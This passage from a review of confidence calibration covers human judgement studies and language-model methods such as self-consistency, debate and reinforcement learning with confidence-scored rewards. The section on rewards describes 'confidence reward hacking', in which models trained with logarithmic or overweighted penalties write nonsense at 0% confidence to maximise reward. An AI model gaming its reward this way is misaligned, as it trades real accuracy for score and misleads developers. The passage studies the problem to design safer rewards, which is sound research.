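The instruction seems to have worked, but the result depends on how one measures the gain. Herzog and Hertwig calculated the gain on each question and took each student's median. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, point out that students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, against 0.7% for those told to assume an error. A repeated answer has a gain of zero, so if the other answers improve and worsen about equally often, the median gain is also zero, even if the improvements are larger. The median was zero for 29 of the 51 students who simply guessed again.

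White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. It fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from about 131 to about 126. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) agree in their reply, *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, that the instruction's advantage depends on the measure, but they argue that the instruction overcomes a real obstacle, people's reluctance to change an answer. The reanalysis is more relevant for anyone who just wants smaller errors, because the instruction made students change more answers without reducing their typical error any further.

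### Averaging two confidence figures

Dates can be too early or too late, but an answer is either right or wrong, so two confidence figures can't fall on opposite sides of the truth. Litvinova, Herzog and colleagues, in *How the “Wisdom of the Inner Crowd” Can Boost Accuracy*, therefore studied confidence separately. Averaging still helps, for a reason that follows from the Brier score. If someone gives the same answer twice, with confidence c₁ and then c₂, the average figure beats a random choice between the two by

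((c₁ − c₂) / 2)²

With figures of 90% and 70%, the gain is 0.01. It is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so it involves no error detection.

Litvinova and colleagues cite 2000 work by Ariely and others that fits this account. Averaging two confidence judgements that draw on the same knowledge improves only calibration. If the judgements draw on different knowledge, as two people's often do, averaging improves discrimination but can make calibration worse.

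Another option is to keep the higher figure. In Litvinova and colleagues' simulations, this beat averaging only on questions that people got right at least 60% of the time. On questions that most people get wrong, such as whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, the more confident judgement is more likely to be mistaken. Averaging did better in all three sets of real judgements the researchers analysed.

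### Agreement among a model's answers

Self-consistency began as a way to choose the most common answer from several attempts. Researchers now also use the share of attempts that agree as a measure of confidence.

This works well for unstable errors. A slip in a long calculation tends to produce a different answer each time, so agreement is low. But a model may repeat a false fact in every attempt, as in the earlier example of the actor's birth year. The table shows results for a made-up model that answers 100 questions ten times each.

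| | Questions | Most common answer | Attempts that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts | 60 | Right | 10 of 10 |
| Slips | 20 | Wrong | 4 of 10 |
| False facts | 20 | Wrong | 10 of 10 |

Every slip ranks below every right answer, but the false facts tie with the right answers, so AUROC is 0.75. If a better model corrects half the slips and none of the false facts, its accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but its AUROC falls to 0.67. AUROC falls because false facts, which agreement can't detect, make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

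Something like this may be happening as models grow. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 further attempts all gave an answer with the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer unstable errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

They then tested how well several methods separate each kind of error from correct answers. The table averages the results for four mid-sized models on two sets of questions. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly.

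| AUROC | Unstable errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Semantic entropy did slightly worse than chance on self-consistent errors because, by definition, these errors never vary, while some correct answers do. P(True) also did worse on them but still provided some information.

A second model can help, much as students gained more from another student's estimate than from their own second guess. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues trained a classifier to detect errors from a model's internal activity, then added the activity of a second model reading the same answer. When they trained on one set of questions and tested on the other, adding the second model raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from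 0.75 to 0.83.

### Agreement compared with stated confidence

Agreement across ten attempts was a much better signal of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors on SimpleQA than the model's written confidence. But models that reason at length may resolve some uncertainty within a single attempt, which would leave less disagreement between attempts.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement between attempts. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 17 tasks in three groups. When a model made several attempts, they averaged the stated confidence of those that gave the most common answer. Their combined score is the plain average of stated confidence and agreement.

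| AUROC | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities and professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 attempt | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 attempts | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 attempts | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 attempts | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 attempts | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 attempts | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

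With the same number of attempts, stated confidence was on average a better signal than agreement in every group. But with eight attempts, agreement was clearly better on law questions (0.668 against 0.594) and on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition (0.900 against 0.817), though the AIME set has only 60 problems.

The combined score is the most useful result. With two attempts, it beat either signal alone with eight. Higher accuracy can't explain this gain, because the program picks an answer at random when two attempts disagree, which makes the chosen answer exactly as likely to be right as a single attempt. The second attempt helps detect which answers are wrong. Averaging the two stated confidence figures without counting agreement raised AUROC by only about 0.02. Combining estimates gave less clear results for coding agents, where one version had the best discrimination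 and another had the best calibration.

A second attempt also helped more than changing the prompt. When Del and colleagues asked the models to check their reasoning before stating their confidence, AUROC fell by 0.024 in mathematics and barely changed elsewhere. But every attempt takes more compute because it repeats a long chain of reasoning. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) avoids this by comparing signs of hedging with signs of checking within a single chain. Its AUROC ranged from 0.77 with Qwen3-4B to 0.84 with the much larger gpt-oss-120b.

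### Making the attempts respond to each other

*Mirror-Consistency* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses the minority answers that ordinary self-consistency discards. When a new answer differs from the current majority, the program asks the model to work out why and suggest what to check. It adds these suggestions to the prompt for later attempts. The confidence figure is the share of attempts that agree at the end.

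The calibration results, for the now obsolete GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen-turbo, come from two sets of arithmetic problems. ECE fell in all four combinations of model and problem set, by 0.002 to 0.093. The largest fall, from 0.196 to 0.103, was for Qwen-turbo on SVAMP. Accuracy there also rose, from 79.1% to 83.0%, which could account for up to 0.04 of the improvement. Huang and colleagues did not report AUROC, so the rest may come from either error detection or a general fall in agreement caused by prompting the model to doubt itself.

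If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the method can't correct it, because the model gets suggestions and reflects only when its answers disagree.

### Teaching Gemma to report its own consistency

If a model could learn to state how consistent its answers would be, users would get that information from a single attempt. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this in a preregistered study of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers to TriviaQA questions, and its confidence had an AUROC of 0.554.

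Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 other TriviaQA questions ten times each and counted the correct answers. He turned each count into a confidence target, from 5% for none correct to 95% for all ten, then trained the model to give its most common answer followed by that figure. He planned to keep only the questions on which the most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model false answers.

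That filter ruined the experiment by removing 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. Most of the remaining 1,107 had a target of 95%, so the model learned to always state high confidence, which was enough to do well in training. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered plan, the experiment had to stop after this result.

Cacioli then repeated the training without the filter. This repair was not part of the plan, so its results are exploratory.

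| 1,000 new TriviaQA questions | Before training | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| Answers at nearly full confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |
| AUROC | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |

The retrained model almost always gave one of two confidence levels. It gave 95% to 498 answers, of which 77.1% were correct, and 5% to 494 answers, of which 22.3% were correct. Its confidence averaged about 75% on correct answers and 26% on wrong ones. It clearly detected errors, although 95% and 5% were both too extreme. When Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions, AUROC was 0.501, so the model must have learned from the targets, not just from practice with the format.

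The improvement came with a 7.5-point drop in accuracy. The false answers in the unfiltered training data probably did not cause the drop, because accuracy fell just as much with the filter. On MMLU, which the training did not include, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the answer format also changed, so this gain is hard to interpret. The study used one model and one training run per condition.

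The term "self-consistency" is also misleading here. Cacioli counted how many of the ten answers were correct, which requires an answer key, rather than how many agreed. If Gemma gave the same wrong answer ten times, his method set the target at 5%, whereas using agreement would have set it at 95%. The training could therefore teach the model to doubt errors that ordinary self-consistency misses. But the result doesn't show that a model can learn to detect its errors from agreement alone.

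### Discussion among people

Discussion lets people learn what others know, but it also gives them practice in defending their own view. In *Interaction with Others Increases Decision Confidence but Not Decision Quality* (Heath and Gonzalez, 1995), people predicting sports results became more confident after talking to others, but their accuracy, calibration and resolution did not improve. In a further experiment, people became more confident by building a case for their choice on their own.

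Discussion can help when it brings in new information. In the geopolitical forecasting tournament, Mellers and colleagues found that forecasters who worked in teams were more accurate than those who worked alone. Team members could share news and reasons for as long as a question stayed open, which people chatting about a match have little chance to do.

### Models that debate each other

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models from 2024 and early 2025, including o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, debate six policy motions. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, both models privately stated their probability of winning.

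Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. If both report 75%, at least one figure must be too high. This test doesn't require knowing who won, which is useful because the AI judges in the study often contradicted one another and sometimes themselves.

Exactly half of all debaters win, so over many debates a calibrated group's estimates of its chances of winning would average 50%. The models' average was well above that and rose in every round. In the opening round of a single debate, both models can give estimates above 50% without being biased, because each has seen only its own speech.

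| Average stated chance of winning | Opening | Rebuttal | Final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Two copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Two copies, told their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished with confidence above 75%. College debaters in a 2007 study by Meer and Van Wesep were also overconfident, averaging 65%, but their individual estimates varied much more than the models' did.

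Telling the models the true odds removed the initial overconfidence on average, though GPT-4o-mini still started at 57% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 36%. The later rise in confidence is more revealing, because evidence from a debate should raise one side's confidence about as much as it lowers the other's, so the average should have stayed at 50%.

The models may have become more confident by building a case, as Heath and Gonzalez's participants did. To test this, a researcher could have a model write all three speeches without an opponent and see whether its confidence still rises. The debate experiment assigned each model a side to defend, so the results may not apply to models that discuss a question to find the right answer.

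Considering the opposite reduced the rise in confidence. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models to think about why they would win and also why their opponent could, average confidence rose by only 3 points, from 67% to 70%, which was still 20 points too high. Without reliable verdicts, they could not tell whether the prompt lowered the losing side's confidence more than the winning side's.

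## Calibration training with feedback in people

Calibration training takes longer than a warning or a list of objections, which takes only a minute or two. People answer many questions, state their confidence in each answer, and then find out how they did. With enough practice, they might learn what being 80% sure should feel like.

### Two kinds of feedback

Outcome feedback gives people the right answers, often with a total score. Performance feedback compares their confidence with their accuracy, for example by telling someone that only 75% of the answers she was 90% sure of were right. She could work out the 75% herself from outcome feedback, but she couldn't tell from the 75% which answers were wrong.

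Performance feedback mainly shows people how far to adjust their confidence estimates. To learn which answers to doubt, they have to know which ones they got wrong and look for what those had in common. Stone and Opel (2000) studied these two kinds of learning separately in an experiment with slides of artworks. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination, while information about the subject itself improved discrimination but made people more overconfident.

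Feedback has not improved calibration in every experiment. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, list many studies in which performance feedback improved calibration and a few in which it did not. In one of the exceptions, a 1988 experiment by Sharp and colleagues, feedback improved resolution instead. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, had people judge whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. Neither of the two kinds of feedback reduced overconfidence in the first two experiments, and only a stronger form of calibration feedback reduced it in the third.

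Outcome feedback can also overcorrect, making people underconfident. In 1987, Arkes and colleagues gave people the right answers to a few especially tough practice questions, which reduced their overconfidence afterwards. Kelly and Mandel cite this experiment as a case of overcorrection. This is a natural result of a short, hard practice test, because people learn that they know less than they thought, but five or so questions are too few to show them where their knowledge is weak.

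### Eleven sessions of 200 questions

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) is the classic training study. In its first experiment, people completed 11 sessions, each with 200 probability judgements followed by detailed feedback. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions showed the same pattern. About a third of the participants had used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

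Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought the speed of the gain suggested that people had learned to make simple adjustments to the numbers they reported. One feedback report is enough to learn this. Someone who sees that her 90% answers were right 75% of the time can write 75% wherever she would have written 90%, and she will learn little from later reports. Learning to recognise wrong answers should take longer, because she would have to discover, topic by topic, which of her hunches mislead her. If people had been learning that, the other ten sessions should have kept helping.

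The training also gave people little chance to learn this. They knew how often they were wrong at each confidence level, but Lichtenstein and Fischhoff never told them the correct answer to any question, so they didn't know which of their answers were wrong.

The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Koriat and colleagues took this as a sign that people had learned more than to write lower numbers, since they could have done that on the new tasks that used the same response scale with different content. But limited transfer would also be expected if people had learned a correction for one level of difficulty, because that correction may be the wrong size for easier or harder questions.

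### The same people months later

A later test of some of the trained people gives this second explanation some support. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tested 15 of them three months to a year after the training, and compared them with 12 untrained people and eight experts, mostly psychologists who had studied probability judgement. Everyone answered 500 two-option questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people.

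Each question involved two numbers, such as two populations, and the researchers classed it as easy if the larger was at least about 1.84 times the smaller. This avoided defining difficulty by the participants' own mistakes, which exaggerates the hard-easy effect. They then measured sensitivity to difficulty:

sensitivity = rise in average confidence from hard to easy questions / rise in accuracy

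A score of 1 is ideal, and 0 means that confidence ignores difficulty altogether. Negative figures for overconfidence in the table mean underconfidence.

| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 68.4% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
| Calibration term | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Answers given 100% confidence | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
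| Share of those that were correct | 85% | 96% | 97% |

The trained group was significantly better calibrated than either of the other groups, so the training seems to have lasted. But ten of the 15 trained people were now underconfident, and as a group they were no more sensitive to difficulty than people with no training. Their accuracy was about 24 points higher on easy questions than on hard ones, but their confidence was only about 7 points higher (a sensitivity of 0.30).

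Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that the trained people would be best calibrated on a test on which they got about 63% right. These people had got about two thirds right both on the test they actually took and in their last training session. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff concluded that they may not have become better judges at all, and may have been "just lucky" to get a test about as hard as the one they had trained on.

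Untrained people were wrong on 15% of the answers they gave with 100% confidence, and trained people on only 4%, which suggests that the training helped. No recalibration formula could achieve this, because it would adjust all the 100% answers in the same way, whereas the trained people had evidently kept 100% for a smaller set of answers that were more likely to be right. However, the groups were not randomly assigned, so some of the difference may have existed before the training.

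All eight experts were underconfident. They had read about overconfidence and seem to have overcorrected for it. They were also clearly more sensitive to difficulty than the others. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of the same research programme, later described them as no more sensitive than untrained people, but the original figures contradict that. The figures can't show whether studying the subject made the experts more sensitive or whether they had been so all along.

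In a 1981 experiment described in the final report, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave ordinary participants extensive instruction in what confidence judgements mean and how they would be scored, but the participants' performance did not change. The report's review of published studies similarly found that personal feedback improved performance but general warnings did not.

### From trivia to petroleum engineering

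Most calibration courses use general-knowledge questions, but employers who buy the training want it to help with the job. In *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019) tested whether the benefit carries over to questions in a person's own field. They had 54 current and recent petroleum students give ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answers to general-knowledge questions. About half then received a personal report with a calibration graph and advice to give wider ranges. Everyone then took a second general-knowledge test and a test on petroleum engineering.

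In the feedback group, the share of ranges containing the truth rose from 42% to 59% on general knowledge, significantly higher than in the control group. On petroleum engineering, the two groups did equally well. Babadimas and colleagues leave open the possibility that about half of the benefit transferred, because the feedback group reached about 50% on petroleum engineering, up from its initial 42%. But the control group scored about as well without any feedback, so the comparison between groups is a safer basis for judging transfer.

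The researchers suggest that students failed to recognise that the lesson applied to their own field. If the students had learned only to widen their ranges, we would expect them to do so on both tests, since both asked for ranges in exactly the same way. They may have thought that the warning was about trivia and that they could trust their own judgement on engineering.

The groups were small and not purely random. Babadimas and colleagues matched the groups on their first scores, then moved two students to the control group after they failed a quiz on the feedback. Also, 72% of the control group had already taken a course on calibration, compared with 40% of the feedback group.

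Even when training transfers, the benefit may just be lower confidence overall. Babadimas and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Bornstein and Zickafoose in which practice on general-knowledge questions made people less overconfident about their eyewitness memories but did not improve their calibration or resolution.

### Seventy intelligence analysts

In the most revealing recent test, Kelly and Mandel recruited 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, with an average of five years' experience, to take a commercial course from Hubbard Decision Research. One of the analysts' organisations had used the course and wanted to know whether it worked.

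The online course takes three to four hours and includes six practice tests, each followed by both kinds of feedback. It teaches a routine for every estimate:

1. Make a first estimate. If the question asks for a range, start with a very wide one.
2. Compare two imaginary games. The first pays $1,000 if the estimate is right, and the second pays $1,000 if a wheel lands in a zone whose size matches the stated confidence. Someone who prefers the first game should raise her confidence, and someone who prefers the wheel should lower it, until she has no preference.
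3. Carry out a premortem on the estimate.
4. Make any further adjustment that the feedback from earlier tests recommends.

For a range, the analyst keeps her confidence fixed and moves each end of the range instead.

The analysts answered 40 questions on the populations of large cities about a week before the course and a couple of days after it. Half asked for a range with a 90% chance of containing the true figure. The other half asked the analysts to judge a statement true or false, for example that New York had more people than Tokyo in 2020, and to give their confidence from 50% to 100%. The analysts were overconfident on the ranges and underconfident on the true-or-false questions, though Kelly and Mandel had expected overconfidence on both.

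The points in the next table are estimates based on the paper's overall averages and significance tests. The effect size, d, is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes.

| | Before | After | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges: overconfidence | about 52 points | about 16 points | 1.17 |
| True or false: underconfidence | about 10 points | about 14 points | 0.37 |

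Both changes were significant, and both were toward less confidence. The share of ranges containing the truth roughly doubled, from about 38% to 74%, which alone would have made the course look very successful. But the true-or-false results alone would have made it look harmful. Accuracy on those questions slipped from 80% to 76%, a difference that narrowly missed significance, so a small drop in confidence would have been appropriate, but average confidence fell about twice as far, from roughly 70% to 62%.

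The improvement on ranges is less impressive than its size suggests. Stated confidence was always 90%, so overconfidence was 90 minus the percentage of ranges that contained the true value. An analyst could have improved her score by doubling the width of every range, without knowing which ranges had been poor, and the course taught analysts to start with wide ranges.

Most of the rest of the course also encouraged lower confidence. It warned trainees several times that they would probably be overconfident, especially at first. Its tables showed slight and extreme overconfidence but only slight underconfidence. In a premortem, people consider only why an estimate might be wrong. Only the betting exercise could raise confidence as easily as lower it.

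Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course made analysts less confident but no better at judging their own answers. The opposite starting points on the two tasks support this well, because better self-knowledge should have raised confidence where it was too low. Their other argument is weaker. They argue that a real gain in self-monitoring should have helped the same people on both tasks, yet improvements on the two were uncorrelated (−0.06 for calibration and −0.10 for bias). But a general habit of lowering confidence should also have produced a correlation, since analysts who responded more strongly to the course would have lowered their confidence more on both tasks. With 20 questions per task, the measured change for each analyst was probably too noisy for the lack of correlation to be strong evidence for either explanation.

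The study had no control group, so it can't show how much would have changed without the course. A 36-point improvement on ranges seems too large to come from practice alone. The 4-point shift on true-or-false questions might have come from a slight difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions, since each had only 20, although Kelly and Mandel matched them for difficulty using an earlier sample.

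They also measured only averages, not the analysts' confidence in right and wrong true-or-false answers separately. The data are public, so someone could still make that comparison.

Lower confidence may have been the wrong aim for this group. Mandel and Barnes had earlier studied more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts and found that Canadian analysts were underconfident. Kelly and Mandel point out that true-or-false questions resemble those forecasts more than ranges do, so the course made analysts worse at the task closer to their job.

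### Football forecasts and weather forecasts

Some training has worked better. In the forecasting tournament, a 45-minute course improved resolution as well as calibration. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) tested a shorter course on 153 business students, who made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. The more challenging version took less than 30 minutes. In an analysis that compared similar students, it modestly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and the Brier score.

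The training was generic and the forecasts were about football, so the result is evidence that calibration training transfers between topics. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it only a proof of concept because the effect was small. The better Brier score also doesn't show that participants learned to detect errors.

The best-calibrated people work in jobs with constant feedback. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, in *Calibration of Probabilities*, found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated, and Kelly and Mandel add racetrack bettors and experienced bridge players. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* also mentions professional oddsmakers. Intelligence analysts rarely get prompt feedback on their forecasts, if they get any.

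Nobody assigned these people to their professions at random, and forecasters who were badly calibrated may have left or never been hired, so the comparison doesn't establish that years of feedback succeed where a few hours of training fail. Their work also suits simple adjustments unusually well. A weather forecaster answers much the same question every day and learns the answer the next, so a correction that worked last month will probably still work. She doesn't have to apply it to a new subject or a different level of difficulty, which is where the trained volunteers and the petroleum students had trouble.

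Most training has much smaller effects than the analysts' results on ranges suggest. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) combined 160 effects from 41 randomised trials with students. Training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations compared with control groups (95% interval 0.14 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained student did better than about 60% of untrained students. With no effect, that figure would be 50%.

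That figure covers many cognitive biases, not only overconfidence, and every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods. It also can't be compared directly with the analysts' d of 1.17, which measures change within the same people without subtracting a control group's change. Still, it is a more realistic guide to what an employer should expect from a course, though Swaryandini and colleagues are unsure whether even this benefit lasts outside the classroom.

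## Training models on scored confidence

People who practise with feedback mostly learn to change the confidence levels they report, and only sometimes learn which of their answers to doubt. Reinforcement learning can give a model this kind of practice on tens of thousands of questions. The model attempts each question several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. If the score depends on the model's stated confidence as well as its answer, training could teach the model to detect its errors, or it could teach the model only how hard its practice questions were.

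### What a right-or-wrong reward leaves out

When developers train models to reason, they usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of guessing who won an obscure award. A guess gets an average reward of 0.05 and "I don't know" gets 0, so any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. If the model also has to state its confidence, a wrong answer still gets 0 whether the stated confidence is high or low, so the training doesn't encourage the model to express doubt.

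Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty for misplaced confidence. With c as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q as the stated confidence,

reward = c − (q − c)²

The penalty is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward works out as

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when the model states its true chance of being right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.84 when it is right and loses 0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. Stating 90% earns 0.99 or loses 0.81, for an average of 0.27. Stating 30% also averages 0.27, because understating confidence lowers the average as much as overstating it by the same amount.

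If a model states the true probability p that its answer is correct, its average reward is p². Replacing the answer that has a 60% chance of being correct with one that has a 20% chance would lower the highest possible average reward from 0.36 to 0.04. The reward therefore favours both choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its probability accurately.

### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

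Without the first term, a model could score perfectly every time by writing nonsense and giving it 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the penalty alone, its accuracy fell to zero.

Adding a reward for correctness doesn't always solve this. A logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit. A wrong answer loses 4.6 points at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%. With a reward of 1 for correctness, a real attempt with a 60% chance of success, reported at 60% confidence, averages −0.07, while deliberate nonsense at 0% confidence scores 0. The two score the same when the attempt's chance of success is about 65%. A larger reward lowers this break-even point, but nonsense still scores higher on hard enough questions. The squared penalty can't exceed 1, so a reward of 1 for correctness is enough on every question.

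Damani and colleagues compared two confidence penalties on a guessing game in which a model saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next one from five options. With the squared penalty, the model was right 34.4% of the time. With the logarithmic penalty, it nearly always gave an invalid answer at 0% confidence, so its accuracy was zero and its expected calibration error (ECE) was also zero. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic penalty lowered accuracy only slightly, from 62.1% to 59.5%.

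More realistic tasks can also produce the collapse. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call it "confidence reward hacking" and set three conditions for a safe reward. Higher confidence must raise the reward for correct answers and lower it for wrong ones, stating the true probability must earn the highest average reward, and a model that does so must earn more on average for answers that are more likely to be right. Damani's reward meets all three. Doubling its squared penalty breaks the last one, because the average reward for an honest attempt becomes 2p² − p, where p is the chance of success, and this is negative whenever p is below 50%.

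The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, after training with four rewards on HotpotQA questions with some source texts removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

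Doubling the penalty reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as the formula predicts. Both unsafe rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero on a set of difficult mathematics problems. On the original HotpotQA, accuracy under both was within a point of accuracy under the ordinary reward, so a developer who tested only on that dataset would have missed the problem.

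The damage can look like better error detection. If a model answers "Unknown" at 0% confidence whenever a question is hard, its AUROC may well rise, because these wrong answers are easy to recognise. A check on error detection after training therefore also has to measure accuracy.

A safe reward can still shift a model's average confidence. Some of the safe rewards that Tan and colleagues designed penalise slight overconfidence less than equally slight underconfidence, and others do the reverse. In most of their experiments, the first kind produced more confident models, much as the content of a calibration course pushed intelligence analysts towards lower confidence.

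### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions lacked one of the two paragraphs needed to answer them, and another third lacked both. In a separate run, they trained the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then ECE, then AUROC.

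| | Before training | Correctness reward | Correctness and confidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53, 0.54 | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.50 | 62.1%, 0.03, 0.69 |
| Trained on HotpotQA, six unfamiliar sets | 53.3%, 0.40, 0.54 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.50 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.68 |
| Trained and tested on mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39, 0.56 | 72.9%, 0.26, 0.47 | 72.7%, 0.10, 0.67 |
| Trained on mathematics, five unfamiliar sets | 47.8%, 0.45, 0.53 | 52.5%, 0.49, 0.52 | 50.9%, 0.25, 0.60 |

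The confidence reward barely reduced accuracy and improved both calibration and discrimination. After training on HotpotQA with the ordinary reward, the model gave nearly every answer a confidence between 85% and 100%, so users could not use its confidence to tell which answers were right.

Most of the improvement on HotpotQA still came from lower average confidence. The Brier score was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.21 with the new one. Assigning 62% confidence to every answer would have scored about 0.235, so only about 0.025 of the gain required information about individual answers. The AUROC of 0.69 confirms that the model had learned to detect some errors.

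The prompt improved calibration less than the reward did. The model was prompted to analyse its answer before stating its confidence and to point out where its thinking could be wrong, which is close to considering the opposite. Adding this analysis to the model trained only for correctness lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on scored confidence had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

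Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to judge the ordinary model's answers. It separated right answers from wrong ones better than the trained model's own confidence did on mathematics (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67), but worse on unfamiliar questions (0.55 against 0.60). When they repeated the HotpotQA training with two other open models, the confidence reward again produced a higher AUROC on unfamiliar questions than the ordinary reward, at 0.65 against 0.53 for OLMo-2-7B and 0.71 against 0.62 for Qwen3-8B.

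### Easier and harder questions

If training had taught the model only how hard HotpotQA was, its confidence would be too low on easier test sets and too high on harder ones, and AUROC would not improve. The next table shows results for each of the six unfamiliar test sets, from easiest to hardest. Each arrow points from the untrained model's result to that of the model trained on scored confidence.

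| Test | Share correct after training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 91% | 0.00 → 0.30 | 0.62 → 0.73 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86% | 0.22 → 0.20 | 0.52 → 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.37 → 0.06 | 0.51 → 0.73 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 45% | 0.49 → 0.19 | 0.59 → 0.72 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 42% | 0.51 → 0.16 | 0.49 → 0.55 |
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.81 → 0.34 | 0.50 → 0.60 |

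AUROC rose on every set, though the gain on GPQA could be due to chance. Calibration got much worse on the easiest set, with an ECE of 0.30. Because 91% of the answers there were correct, overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of that error, so most of it must be underconfidence. By the same reasoning, most of the error on SimpleQA must be overconfidence.

These limits also imply that average confidence was between 61% and 79% on CommonsenseQA and between 22% and 46% on SimpleQA. Confidence therefore fell by between 15 and 57 points from the first set to the second, while accuracy fell by 79 points, so the model was less confident on the harder set, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy.

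The model was best calibrated where it got about 60% of questions right, both on TriviaQA and on HotpotQA itself. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated a similar figure, 63%, for their trained volunteers. The model seems to have learned some error detection that carried over to new subjects, and an average level of confidence that did not.

### Averaging over users who accept different risks

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) arrived at the same reward by starting from what users need. The three-point penalty for a wrong answer in the earlier example suits someone who wants an answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be right, but one model has to serve users with different thresholds.

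The researchers first put a random threshold in each training prompt and told the model to answer only if its confidence was above that threshold. This failed because the model refused about equally often whatever the threshold, and it refused too many questions even when wrong answers carried no penalty.

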